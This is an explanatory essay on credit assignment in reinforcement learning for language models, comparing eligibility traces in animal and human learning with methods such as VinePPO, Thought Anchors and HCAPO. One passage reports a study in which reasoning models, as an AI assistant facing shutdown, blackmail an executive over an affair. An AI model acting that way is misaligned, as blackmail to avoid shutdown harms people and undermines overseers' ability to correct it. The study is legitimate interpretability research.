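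Another approach is to restore the missing value estimates. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) train a value model that estimates the value of a partial answer from several other attempts at the same task and their rewards, which serve as examples of where similar beginnings lead. The paper reports that, at sufficient scale, this gives accurate advantages for individual tokens and the model being trained improves faster. With such estimates, TD errors would again differ from one token to the next, and a trace could distribute credit according to where the chance of success had changed.

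## How animals and people credit one action in a sequence

Animals and people also have to work out which of their recent actions led to a reward. The leading explanation of how the brain does this is the three-factor learning rule. When two nerve cells are active together, they leave a temporary flag on the connection between them, and a later signal such as dopamine turns the flag into a lasting change. This flag is the biological counterpart of the eligibility trace, and in most experiments it lasts only seconds. Mice that receive a reward at first repeat much of what they were doing just before it, then gradually narrow their behavior to the action that produced it. People can credit choices further back, and with detailed feedback they can avoid crediting choices that made no difference.

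### The three-factor rule

A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. Under the classical Hebbian rule, it changes strength when both neurons are active together. That rule alone cannot explain learning from delayed rewards, because neurons fire within milliseconds and a reward may come seconds later. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review a rule that bridges the gap by splitting the change into two stages:

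deᵢⱼ/dt = η f(xⱼ) g(yᵢ) − eᵢⱼ/τ

dwᵢⱼ/dt = eᵢⱼ M(t)

In the first equation, xⱼ is the activity of the sending neuron and yᵢ is the state of the receiving one. The functions f and g describe how strongly each contributes, and η is a learning rate. Because the equation multiplies the two contributions, the flag eᵢⱼ rises only when both are present. Otherwise it decays at a rate set by τ. If τ is one second, 37% of the flag remains after one second and 2% after four.

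In the second equation, the strength of the synapse, wᵢⱼ, changes only while the synapse is flagged and the third factor, M, is present. A negative M weakens a flagged synapse. In models of reward learning, M is the reward minus the expected reward, and dopamine is the main candidate for carrying it. The equation then has the same form as the update in TD(λ), which multiplies a trace by a TD error.

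Dopamine neurons send their signal to large regions of the brain at once, much as GRPO applies one advantage to every token in a response. Learning can still be specific, because only synapses flagged by recent activity respond to the signal. Some synapses will be flagged by coincidence, but over many trials only those whose flags correlate with reward become consistently stronger.

The flag's duration has to suit the behaviour. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk three times, for about a second each time, and succeeds on the third attempt. A flag much shorter than a second disappears before the reward arrives, while a much longer one gives the failed attempts almost as much credit as the successful one. Theorists therefore assumed, before experimenters had good measurements, that the flag lasts roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions.

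### How long the flag lasts

Experimenters measure the flag by activating both sides of a synapse, waiting, and then supplying the third factor. Gerstner and colleagues compare results from the striatum (which helps select actions), the cortex, and the hippocampus (which supports memory for places and events).

| Region | Third factor | Effect | Delay that worked | Delay that was too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
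| Striatum | dopamine | strengthening | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Cortex | noradrenaline | strengthening | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cortex | serotonin | weakening | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hippocampus | dopamine | weakening becomes strengthening | 1 minute | 30 minutes |

The striatal result is closest to what the theory of reward learning predicts. Dopamine that arrived about one second before the paired activity began had no effect, so the order of events matters as well as the delay. In the hippocampus, Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015) found in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* that later dopamine could reverse the direction of a synaptic change. But the dopamine in that experiment lasted about ten minutes, and Gerstner and colleagues suspect that the process has more to do with stabilising memories than with crediting actions.

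The hippocampus also has a faster mechanism, behavioural time scale plasticity. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire when an animal is at a particular location. Experimenters can give a cell a new preferred location by triggering a plateau potential, a prolonged electrical surge in the cell, as a mouse runs past the chosen point. Synapses active within a few seconds before or after the surge then change. Gerstner and colleagues argue that setting the flag still requires some response in the receiving neuron. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) follows later evidence that the sending neuron's activity is enough, which makes this a two-factor rule.

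In Cone and Shouval's model, each synapse has one trace for strengthening and another for weakening. After repeated laps its strength settles at:

w = I₊ / (I₊ + I₋)

I₊ and I₋ measure how much each trace overlaps in time with the signal from the surge. The starting strength does not appear in the formula, so an older preferred location eventually disappears. It fades most slowly when it is far from the new one, because its traces barely overlap with the signal, so connections far from the credited moment can keep their old strength for a long time.

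Whole animals can learn across longer delays than most of these flags allow. *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens* gives typical limits of 1–3 seconds for licking or pressing a lever and 10–60 seconds for approaching a reward. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* puts the half-life of a delayed reward's effect on behaviour at tens of seconds. Cues between the action and the reward could account for some of the difference, because once a sound reliably predicts food, it can trigger dopamine release soon after the action.

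### Rewarding one movement

In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) rewarded one spontaneous movement among everything a mouse did in an open box. Most experiments on reward instead give the animal a lever or a feeding port, which limits what it can do and where. A sensor on the mouse's head recorded its motion, and software assigned each 0.3-second segment to one of about 35 movements in that animal's repertoire. When the mouse made the target movement, a laser activated its dopamine neurons about 50 milliseconds later, causing a burst of dopamine similar to the response to sugar. Ten control mice lacked the light-sensitive protein that makes the neurons respond to the laser.

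The 15 stimulated mice made the target movement more often after only 10 to 15 stimulations. Movements similar to the target also became more frequent at first, while dissimilar ones became rarer. As training continued, many of the similar movements declined again, until the target dominated. Mislabelling cannot explain the early rise in similar movements, because the wrong movement set off the laser in only about one of every 98,000 triggers. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar movements activate overlapping groups of neurons, so dopamine that follows one movement also strengthens synapses involved in the others.

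Timing mattered independently of similarity. Transitions between movements became more frequent early in training if they had tended to occur in the 1.2 seconds before the target or during the period when stimulation would later arrive. Transitions that usually came afterwards did not. The movements before the target correspond to step 1 of the sum-of-cubes example, which TD(λ) credited only because it came just before the decisive step.

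Tang and colleagues then switched the reward from the first movement to a very different one. The first movement fell back to its original frequency, and the second went through the same broad increase and gradual narrowing. Delivering stimulation at the same rate but at random times broke the link between movement and reward, which returned once stimulation again followed the movement.

These results show how often the mice made each movement, but not whether they also performed the movements that became rarer less well. Tang and colleagues also caution that a mouse in a bare box has a limited range of behaviours, and that the period over which dopamine credits earlier behaviour may differ in richer surroundings.

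### Two movements and the gap between them

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues required two movements, T1 and then T2. Once a mouse had made T1, its next T2 triggered the laser, no matter how much time had passed or what the mouse had done in between. For each mouse, they chose two movements that it already made in that order, typically 2 to 10 seconds apart.

Fourteen of the 15 mice learned the sequence. Those whose two movements naturally occurred close together learned quickly and refined both at about the same time, with each target movement becoming more frequent relative to movements resembling it. Mice with long initial gaps between the movements needed more sessions and often improved suddenly once the typical gap fell below 2–4 seconds. Neither the original frequency of the sequence nor the similarity of the two movements explained the difference in learning speed, which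 remained when Tang and colleagues compared mice after equal numbers of rewards.

The slow learners first refined T2, which immediately preceded the dopamine. During this stage, T1 began to occur more often in the seconds before the reward, although the mice still did not favour it over similar movements. They refined T1 only once they were performing it closer to the reward. This would be expected if dopamine can credit only the last few seconds of behaviour, because an earlier action, even a necessary one, would receive little credit until the gap shrank.

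The experiment also shows how a learner can overcome a short trace without lengthening it. The mice could make the two movements closer together because nothing they did in between was necessary.

### The time between rewards

These accounts treat dopamine as a teaching signal and usually assume that each additional reward adds to learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. Mice with a minute between trials began to lick in anticipation after an average of 94 pairings of tone and reward, while mice with ten minutes between trials needed only 8.8. Both groups took about the same total training time, so the extra rewards in the first group did not speed up learning.

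Groups with half-minute and five-minute intervals showed the same tenfold difference, needing 176 and 17 pairings respectively. The rule failed at one-hour intervals, where mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3. Further experiments ruled out the number of trials per day, the time spent in the apparatus and the number of tones as explanations. When the sugar followed only half the tones, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn. This suggests that the time between rewards, rather than the time between tones, controls how many rewards mice need.

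Burke and colleagues explain the result with a retrospective model. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the cue comes before a reward, then converts this into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

The model updates the first term on the right only at rewards, but the fraction continuously. Each update at a reward must be larger when rewards are further apart, so that both reflect the same stretch of past experience.

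The same calculation works for a reasoning step. Suppose the model attempts the sum-of-cubes problem 100 times and succeeds 30 times. It uses the identity in step 2 in 25 attempts, and 20 of those succeed, so 20 of the 30 successes contain the identity. Multiplying 20/30 by 0.30/0.25 gives 0.80, the chance of success after step 2. Subtracting the overall success rate of 0.30 gives the step's advantage, 0.50. If all 100 attempts begin by naming the numbers a and b, that step appears in every success, but the chance of success after it is still 0.30, so its advantage is zero. A learner that looks back from successes can therefore identify a decisive step only if it also accounts for how often the step occurs across all attempts.

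Standard TD models did not reproduce the pattern with any of the settings that Burke and colleagues tried. A version with a learning rate adjusted by hand to the time between rewards came closer. The timing of dopamine signals was also hard to reconcile with TD learning. Once a cue predicts a reward, a missing reward should produce a negative TD error, and therefore a dip in dopamine. In mice that received sugar after half the tones, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dips appeared only after about 107. In the retrospective model, dopamine controls when and how much an animal learns instead of representing a TD error.

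The model comes from the same research group as the experiments, and other theories could still explain the data. The task was also simple: the mice learned what a single tone predicted, and did not have to choose among actions or assign credit within a sequence. The finding therefore casts more doubt on what M represents in the three-factor rule than on whether synapses carry flags.

The time between rewards has no direct counterpart in language model training, but GRPO has a weaker version of the same pattern. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a correct answer receives more credit when correct answers are rare. If the share of correct answers falls from 10% to 5%, the credit for each rises from 3.0 to about 4.4, whereas halving the frequency of rewards in Burke's experiment roughly doubled the learning from each.

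### Crediting a choice two steps back

Human experiments can test directly whether a single reward reinforces choices made before the last one. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (Lehmann, Xu and colleagues, 2019), participants tried to find a goal by choosing one of two actions at each of a series of pictures, sounds or screen positions. On the first attempt, any three actions led to the goal by the same route, and the program then fixed the chosen actions as the correct ones. On the second attempt, participants began somewhere new, and their first action took them to a state they had already visited, either one or two steps before the goal.

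In TD learning without a trace, one reward improves only the last choice, so people two steps back should choose at random and repeat their earlier action half the time. They repeated it 85% of the time. In a control experiment that brought people back to the same state without any reward in between, they repeated it 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. The control had only ten participants and 32 repetitions, too small to rule out a modest habit of repeating actions, but that would not account for 85%. Participants' pupils also widened more when they saw the earlier state again after the reward, which Lehmann and colleagues interpret as a sign that its value had changed.

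Models that included a trace fitted the choices better than models without one. The estimated λ was 0.69 for positions on the screen, 0.81 for pictures and 0.96 for sounds. If future rewards are not discounted, the credit remaining after ten more decisions would be 2%, 12% and 66%, respectively. After 100 decisions, even the trace for sounds would fall to 2%, so such traces could not carry credit through a long reasoning chain.

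In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) found similar values, between 0.64 and 0.79, in a task without rewards. People responded to 1,500 stimuli in a row, and their reaction times showed which one they expected next. When one stimulus followed another, people responded to it about 30 milliseconds faster if it had recently appeared two places after that other stimulus. A trace predicts this improvement after one exposure, whereas passing the information back one step at a time would take longer.

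However, these findings do not show that people use the synaptic flag. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a learner could instead store the whole episode and replay it after the reward, which would have the same effect on the next choice.

### Seconds or decisions

A synaptic flag fades with time, while TD(λ) reduces its trace once per step. Lehmann and colleagues could not tell these two kinds of decay apart in their data because the interval between choices varied little. When they modelled decay in continuous time, the trace lasted about ten seconds, or two to three choices.

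Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next?*, varied the time between decisions. Participants moved through a network of 11 images towards a goal, choosing one of four actions at each image. After each choice the screen stayed blank for 0.5, 2 or 8 seconds. A trace that decayed with a time constant of ten seconds would keep about 95% of its strength across the shortest gap and 45% across the longest, so participants should have learned less well with longer gaps. The 11 participants learned equally well with all three. A second experiment, with 12 people and gaps of 0.5, 2 and 6 seconds, also found no difference. They conclude that the trace decays with the number of decisions rather than with elapsed time.

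The conclusion rests on finding no difference in two small groups, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. When Tartaglia and colleagues fitted a trace model to the first experiment, the estimated λ did differ at the longest gap. However, the trace model fit people's choices less well than a model that stored the shortest known path to the goal. People may therefore have relied on memory for the route, which would explain why a pause did little harm.

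If credit decays with each decision, routine activity between two choices need not weaken the link between them, as in the selective traces of Chelu and colleagues. Applying this rule to a language model would require identifying which tokens represent decisions.

### Skipping the choices in between

A trace gives some credit to every recent choice, including irrelevant ones. Someone who knows which choice produced a reward can credit that one alone. Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026), in *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, tested when people do this. Their 142 participants chose between pairs of symbols. Four of the eight symbols paid out immediately and the other four two trials later, so a payment could include money from both the current choice and an earlier one.

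Participants saw only the total in one session and the immediate and delayed amounts separately in the other. In their first session, participants who saw separate amounts chose the better symbol 71% of the time, compared with 61% for those who saw totals.

Maulhardt and colleagues compared an eligibility trace with a "tabular" strategy that assigns the delayed amount only to the choice made two trials earlier. People relied more on the tabular strategy when they saw the amounts separately than when they saw only totals. A positive delayed amount made them more likely to repeat the delayed-payment choice that produced it, and this effect was about twice as large when the amounts were separate. A mixture of both strategies fitted best overall, although with totals it was not clearly better than the trace alone.

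The totals also made the task harder, which may have contributed to the change in strategy. The tabular model has the correct two-trial delay built in, so its fit does not explain how people discover the delay. Still, the experiment suggests that people assign credit broadly, based on timing, when feedback is ambiguous, and more selectively when feedback shows where a reward came from. An outcome reward for a reasoning chain resembles the total because it combines the effects of every step in one number.

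### What carries over to reasoning chains

The early spread of credit in Tang's mice resembles the way GRPO credits steps that accompany a decisive one. Repetition corrects either error only if the credited behaviours sometimes occur separately. The mice could distinguish the target from similar movements because those movements did not trigger the laser. If a language model always wrote "clearly" before using the identity for a³ + b³, and never elsewhere, outcome rewards would make both the word and the identity more likely, because they could not separate the two.

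The limit of a few seconds on a synapse's flag does not apply to language models, because the training program stores every token of an answer and can adjust the first as easily as the last. Algorithms for language models use decaying traces to reduce noise. The program can also calculate how each parameter affected the probability of each token, whereas the simple three-factor rule sends the same signal to every flagged synapse. The remaining difficulty for language models is deciding which tokens deserve the credit.

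The most important difference is that the steps of a solution can depend on one another. A mouse has a fixed amount of time in the box, so more of one movement means less of others, and it can abandon most of its movements and still receive dopamine. The different steps that a language model could write at one point in a solution compete in a similar way. Making the identity more likely makes other second steps less likely, which doesn't harm the solution. But within one solution, a decisive step may need the result of a step with no advantage, as step 5 needs step 4.

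Tang's two-movement task comes closer to a proof, because T2 earned a reward only if T1 had come first. But T2 depended on T1 only through the rule that controlled the laser. A mouse could perform T2 without T1, and it learned faster once it had shortened the interval between them. In the sum-of-cubes solution, by contrast, closing the interval between the two decisive steps would remove the calculations of 8,000 and 5,460.

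## Finding the decisive steps in a chain of reasoning

Sparse credit can only be as good as the method that picks the steps. The most direct method restarts the model from each point in a chain and counts how often it succeeds, but reliable counts take many restarts. Measuring token entropy takes almost no extra compute, but entropy can also be high when the model is only choosing between synonyms. Hindsight methods re-estimate each step's contribution once the outcome is known, but the practical versions depend on rough approximations. In experiments with restarts, sentences that set a plan or express doubt changed the answer more than calculations did. The calculations may still be necessary, because a step has little measured influence if the model almost always gets it right.

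### Restarting from each step

A language model can resume from any point in a solution if it is given the question and the text so far, whereas most reinforcement learning environments can restart only from the beginning. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) uses this ability to replace the value network in PPO. After each step, the model writes K new completions, and their success rate is the estimated value at that point. VinePPO computes each step's advantage from these estimates and gives it to every token in the step. The model does not train on the extra completions.

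The estimates are correct on average for any K, but they are noisy. Each restart either succeeds or fails, so the standard error of an estimated value is:

√(V(1 − V) / K)

An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its squared error is the sum of their squared errors. The errors in the sum-of-cubes example are as follows.

| Step | True advantage | Standard error with 9 restarts | Standard error with 100 restarts |
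|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

VinePPO uses nine restarts by default, which is usually enough to notice step 2 but not to separate step 5 from its neighbours. Step 3's true advantage is zero, but its estimate would be at least 0.2 away from zero about 37% of the time. In a chain with 100 steps like it, about 37 would look at least as important as step 5 is. With 100 restarts, fewer than one in 1,000 such steps would. Halving the error in an estimate takes four times as many restarts.

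This noise does less harm in VinePPO than it would under strictly sparse credit. VinePPO trains on every estimate, so the errors cancel over many chains. In a test with 1, 3 and 9 restarts, it worked even with one, although accuracy rose with each increase. A method that keeps only the largest estimates favors steps whose estimates are high by chance, so some of the steps it keeps will have no real advantage, and the estimates for the rest will be too high on average.

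Value networks can be less accurate than estimates from a few restarts. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a value network and VinePPO, which used nine restarts per step, on a 7-billion-parameter model solving MATH problems. They used 256 restarts per step as the reference. The value network came within 0.05 of the reference at up to 65% of steps, and VinePPO did so at 70–90%. Nine restarts can only produce multiples of one ninth, none of which is within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. VinePPO's high score therefore implies that most points in these solutions were close to certain success or certain failure. The researchers also had the model write five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method could identify the best one. For most of training, the value network did little better than chance. Its estimates also became less accurate towards the end of a solution, while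 VinePPO's became more accurate.

Restarts made each round of training up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy 1.5 and 3 times sooner overall, respectively, because each round was more effective. The method is less favourable for long chains, because the computation spent on restarts grows with the square of the chain's length. Ten times as many steps require ten times as many restarts, each about ten times as long.

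*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) estimates the value of each point in an answer without sampling extra completions. Its method, TEMPO, arranges the answers that GRPO has already sampled into a tree, where answers share a branch until their text differs. The value at each point is the average reward of the answers that pass through it. TEMPO beat PPO and GRPO on mathematical and medical questions in comparable time, with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. However, once an answer has a branch to itself, its estimated value equals its own reward from then on, so the tree provides no information about later steps. Two answers that express the same idea in different words also separate at the first differing word.

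### Which sentences change the answer

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used restarts to study a model rather than to train it. The researchers chose ten MATH questions that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The model wrote 100 new continuations from the start of every sentence, or about 14,000 for an average solution. If each continuation were half the length of a solution, analysing one solution would require generating about 30 million tokens.

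Their measure, counterfactual importance, compares the final answers that follow a sentence with those that follow when the model writes something different in its place:

importance = KL[ p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence) ]

KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart. A sentence that makes a correct answer more likely can score the same as one that makes it less likely, so training would also need the success rates. A restart often produces the original sentence again in other words, which doesn't show what would happen without it, so Bogdan and colleagues kept only replacements with a clearly different meaning.

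A language model sorted the sentences by function. Calculations made up 33% of them, recalled facts 20%, plans 15.5%, and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, 14%. Plans and expressions of uncertainty consistently had higher importance than calculations and recalled facts. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family, showed the same pattern on the same questions. The finding is based on only ten questions, all of medium difficulty for the first model.

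One question asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer declined between sentences 6 and 12. That chance rose sharply in sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The conversion led to the correct answer, which is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

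An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gives the opposite ranking. Calculations have the largest effect, because the model often cannot state a result until it has worked it out. Forced answers measure how much of the work is complete, so they miss sentence 13, which set the solution on the right course but did not yet supply a number. Restarts detect its effect because they measure where the solution is heading.

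Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mainly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Disabling 512 of these heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads reduced it to 37%. But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences as measured by restarts (rank correlation 0.22).

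### Influential steps and necessary steps

The low importance of calculations has a simple explanation. Let p be the probability that the model takes a particular step, Q its chance of success afterwards, and Q′ its chance of success if it does something else. The value before the step is the weighted average pQ + (1 − p)Q′. Subtracting this from Q gives the advantage:

A = (1 − p)(Q − Q′)

For step 2 of the sum-of-cubes example, p is 0.25 and Q is 0.80. In every 100 attempts, 75 do not use the identity, and 10 of those succeed, so Q′ is 0.13. The advantage is therefore 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5.

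For step 4, suppose the model multiplies 3 × 91 × 20 correctly 99 times in 100 and that a wrong product always leads to a wrong answer. The step now matters more, since Q − Q′ is 0.80. But its advantage is only 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, because the model multiplies correctly in almost every restart.

A step is influential if it changes the chance of success compared with what the model would usually have done. It is necessary if the answer fails without it. Step 4 is necessary but hardly influential, so training that selects steps by advantage will skip it. The learning signal returns if the model becomes less reliable at this step. If the model got the product right 90% of the time, a correct product would have an advantage of 0.08 and a wrong one −0.72. Nine restarts could detect the −0.72 in a single chain, but not the 0.08.

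Counterfactual importance should come closer to measuring necessity because it discards replacements that resemble the original sentence. But few replacements remain when that sentence is a calculation. Bogdan and colleagues found that the model was less likely to write something different when they resampled a calculation than when they resampled a plan, and they warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements. The model may also skip a calculation and perform it a few sentences later, in which case the answer stays the same and the calculation appears unimportant.

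In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed a sentence and, each time its content reappeared, resampled from that point until it no longer did. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then measured importance using only continuations in which the content never reappeared.

They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each model, they analysed 20 chains that ended in blackmail. Under the original measure, all kinds of sentence had similar importance. Under the stricter one, planning sentences stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. The correction therefore changed the ranking substantially. The scenario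 contained no calculations, so it doesn't show how sentences that calculate would rank.

Macar and colleagues also found that editing a chain by hand is a poor substitute for restarts. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had written at the same point in the chain had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit its surroundings. This complicates the faithfulness test proposed by Nwadike and colleagues. If a model still answers 2,540 after someone replaces 5,460 with 5,360, it may never have used step 4, or it may have corrected the error.

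### Entropy and synonyms

Token entropy requires no restarts, because the model already computes the probability of every possible next token. It measures how spread out those probabilities are, but not whether the choice of token affects the conclusion. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of "company" and "company's". If both are likely, entropy is high, but either choice leads to the same conclusion.

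They use entropy only to find candidates, then test each one. At the positions with the highest entropy, they replace the token with each of several likely alternatives, have the model complete the response several times, and record how often the final answer differs from the original. If any alternative changes the answer often enough, the position counts as a forking token. Testing five alternatives at each of 20 positions, with ten completions each, would take 1,000 completions.

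The test has its own weaknesses. It does not compare the result with fresh completions from the original token. After step 2 of the sum-of-cubes example, 20% of completions fail even if nothing changes, so a harmless substitution would appear to alter the answer 20% of the time. The threshold must be high enough to allow for this. The search also begins with high-entropy positions, so it cannot find important errors the model makes confidently.

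Pang and colleagues applied the test to an 8-billion-parameter model that decided whether two figures in financial documents referred to the same fact. When the model had first learned from human-written explanations, its forking tokens included words specific to the task, such as "different" and "annual". After RLVR alone, they were mostly general words such as "but", "if" and "because". Similar connecting words had high entropy in the study by Wang and colleagues, so high entropy can sometimes identify forking tokens, although some connecting words are interchangeable and don't mark a change in the reasoning.

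### Crediting steps in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment compares the probability of a step before and after the outcome is known. It applies Bayes' rule, as the retrospective model of Burke and colleagues does, and expresses the result as a ratio:

ρ = p(step | success) / p(step) = V(after the step) / V(before the step)

A = V(before the step) × (ρ − 1)

For the identity in step 2, the ratio is 0.67/0.25 = 2.67, which recovers the advantage of 0.5. Hindsight could replace restarts only if estimating p(step | success) took less computation than the restarts do.

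He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, show how this ratio relates to entropy. They consider how much, on average, knowledge of the outcome would change the probabilities of the next token. This quantity is the mutual information between the token and the outcome:

I(token; outcome) = H(token) − H(token | outcome) ≤ H(token)

Entropy is therefore an upper limit on hindsight credit. When the next token is almost certain, the outcome can't provide much information about it. But high entropy doesn't imply high credit, because the model may be split between synonyms that lead to the same outcome. He and colleagues describe entropy as a capacity for credit rather than an estimate of it.

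The limit also applies only to the average over all the tokens the model might write. If the model writes the correct product in step 4 with probability 0.99 and a single wrong one otherwise, the entropy is about 0.06, far below the 0.672 cutoff for the top fifth of tokens in Wang and colleagues' data. When the model writes the wrong product, that token has an advantage of about −0.79, but an entropy filter would skip it.

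He and colleagues found the most lasting gains when they trained on high-entropy tokens, and built a variant of GRPO, called HAPO, that raises the credit of uncertain tokens and lowers that of confident ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HAPO averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for GRPO and 47.9% for each of the two next-best entropy-based methods. However, at the published settings, HAPO's formula can change a token's credit by at most 10%, so it is unclear how much of the nearly five-point gain over GRPO comes from placing credit better. The paper presents the training results as indirect evidence and does not measure the credit that individual tokens deserved.

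*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method for training agents, which are models that act over many turns, for instance by clicking through a website. To estimate hindsight probabilities, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates the probability the model then assigns to each past action. This step takes about 8% of training time because the model only scores existing text. HCAPO then adds the resulting credit to GRPO's uniform credit.

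The weak point of HCAPO's ratio is its denominator, which is the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the attempt. The exact ratio divides instead by the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. For the sum-of-cubes solution, the two ratios differ greatly when we use the probability of each step as a whole.

| Step | Probability beforehand | Probability given success | Exact ratio | Ratio to the chain's average |
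|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.07 |

The approximation ranks the most decisive step last, because a clever step may remain less predictable than routine work even when the model is given the successful outcome. HCAPO averages over the tokens of each action, which would narrow the gaps between scores but still rank step 2 last. A safeguard limits the harm by preventing the hindsight term from penalising any action in a successful attempt.

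The approximation may work better for finding pointless actions, since these remain improbable in hindsight. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, HCAPO shortened the average attempt to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Another method, which groups attempts by the states they pass through, reached 72.8% and 90.8%, and its differences from HCAPO are within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues note that adding the outcome makes the prompt unlike those the model normally receives, and that small models may judge past actions less precisely.

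### Joint effects and self-correction

Even exact advantages can misrepresent the contributions of steps that work together. Suppose a solution needs two results, the model gets each right half the time, and neither is useful alone. The chance of success is 0.25 at the start, 0.50 after one correct result and 1.00 after both. The earlier result has an advantage of 0.25 and the later one 0.50, although they contribute equally. Writing them in the other order would swap the credit. Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all possible orders, remove this dependence on order but require much more computation.

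Redundant steps have the opposite problem. Suppose the model makes an error and always follows it with two checks, either of which would expose it. The model's chance of success is already 1 before the first check, so neither check has any advantage, even though the answer would be wrong if both were removed. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not fully account for such cases.

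Influence can also be spread over so many steps that none is decisive. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, led a model towards a wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied longer and longer portions of it into a prompt that did not contain the hint. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. A method that credited only a few sentences would miss most of this effect.

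Self-correction hides errors in a similar way. If the model writes a wrong product in step 4 but catches nine out of ten such mistakes, its chance of success drops only from 0.80 to 0.72. Individual errors matter less as the model gets better at correcting itself. It may also correct an error without saying so in the text. For example, it might write 5,640 in step 4, then subtract 5,460 in step 5 and reach the right answer. The false statement would have little or no effect on its chance of success, even though the two written steps would be inconsistent. Human graders who label each step would still mark the product as wrong, because they judge whether a step is correct, not whether it affected the outcome.

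### Many methods, few comparisons

Zhang's survey lists 56 methods for credit assignment in language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Of these, 21 concern reasoning, 31 concern agents or both, and 4 concern groups of agents working together. Zhang examined 42 of the papers in detail and found that 32 of the methods respond to the lack of a reliable way to check intermediate steps.

The survey does not rank the methods, because the papers' results are too different to compare directly. Comparisons within a single paper can also be indirect. For example, Tan and colleagues took the scores of competing methods from earlier publications, although they matched the published settings.

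The methods also measure different things and call them all credit. A step's measured contribution depends on the alternative that replaces it, the model that continues from there and the way the answer is graded. Zhang therefore ranks the evidence by strength, with experiments that return to the same state and try a different action at the top. Scores from value networks, judges or changes in probability are only predictions until someone checks them against such experiments.

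Restarting a model from the same text does not exactly restore its internal state, which can add noise to the estimates, so Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical restarts to measure how much they vary. The problem is more serious for agents, because the text may omit something that affected the outcome, such as a change on a website. Zhang proves that in such cases it may be impossible to tell from a record of the text, actions and rewards even whether an action helped or harmed.

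Zhang proposes that each paper state which alternative it compares a step with, how it restores the earlier state and how uncertain its estimates are. Papers should also test the credit method separately, keeping the model, data and computing budget the same. A useful check on entropy and hindsight scores would be to run several hundred restarts per step on a small set of chains and count how many of the decisive steps each method finds.

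## What happens to steps that receive no credit

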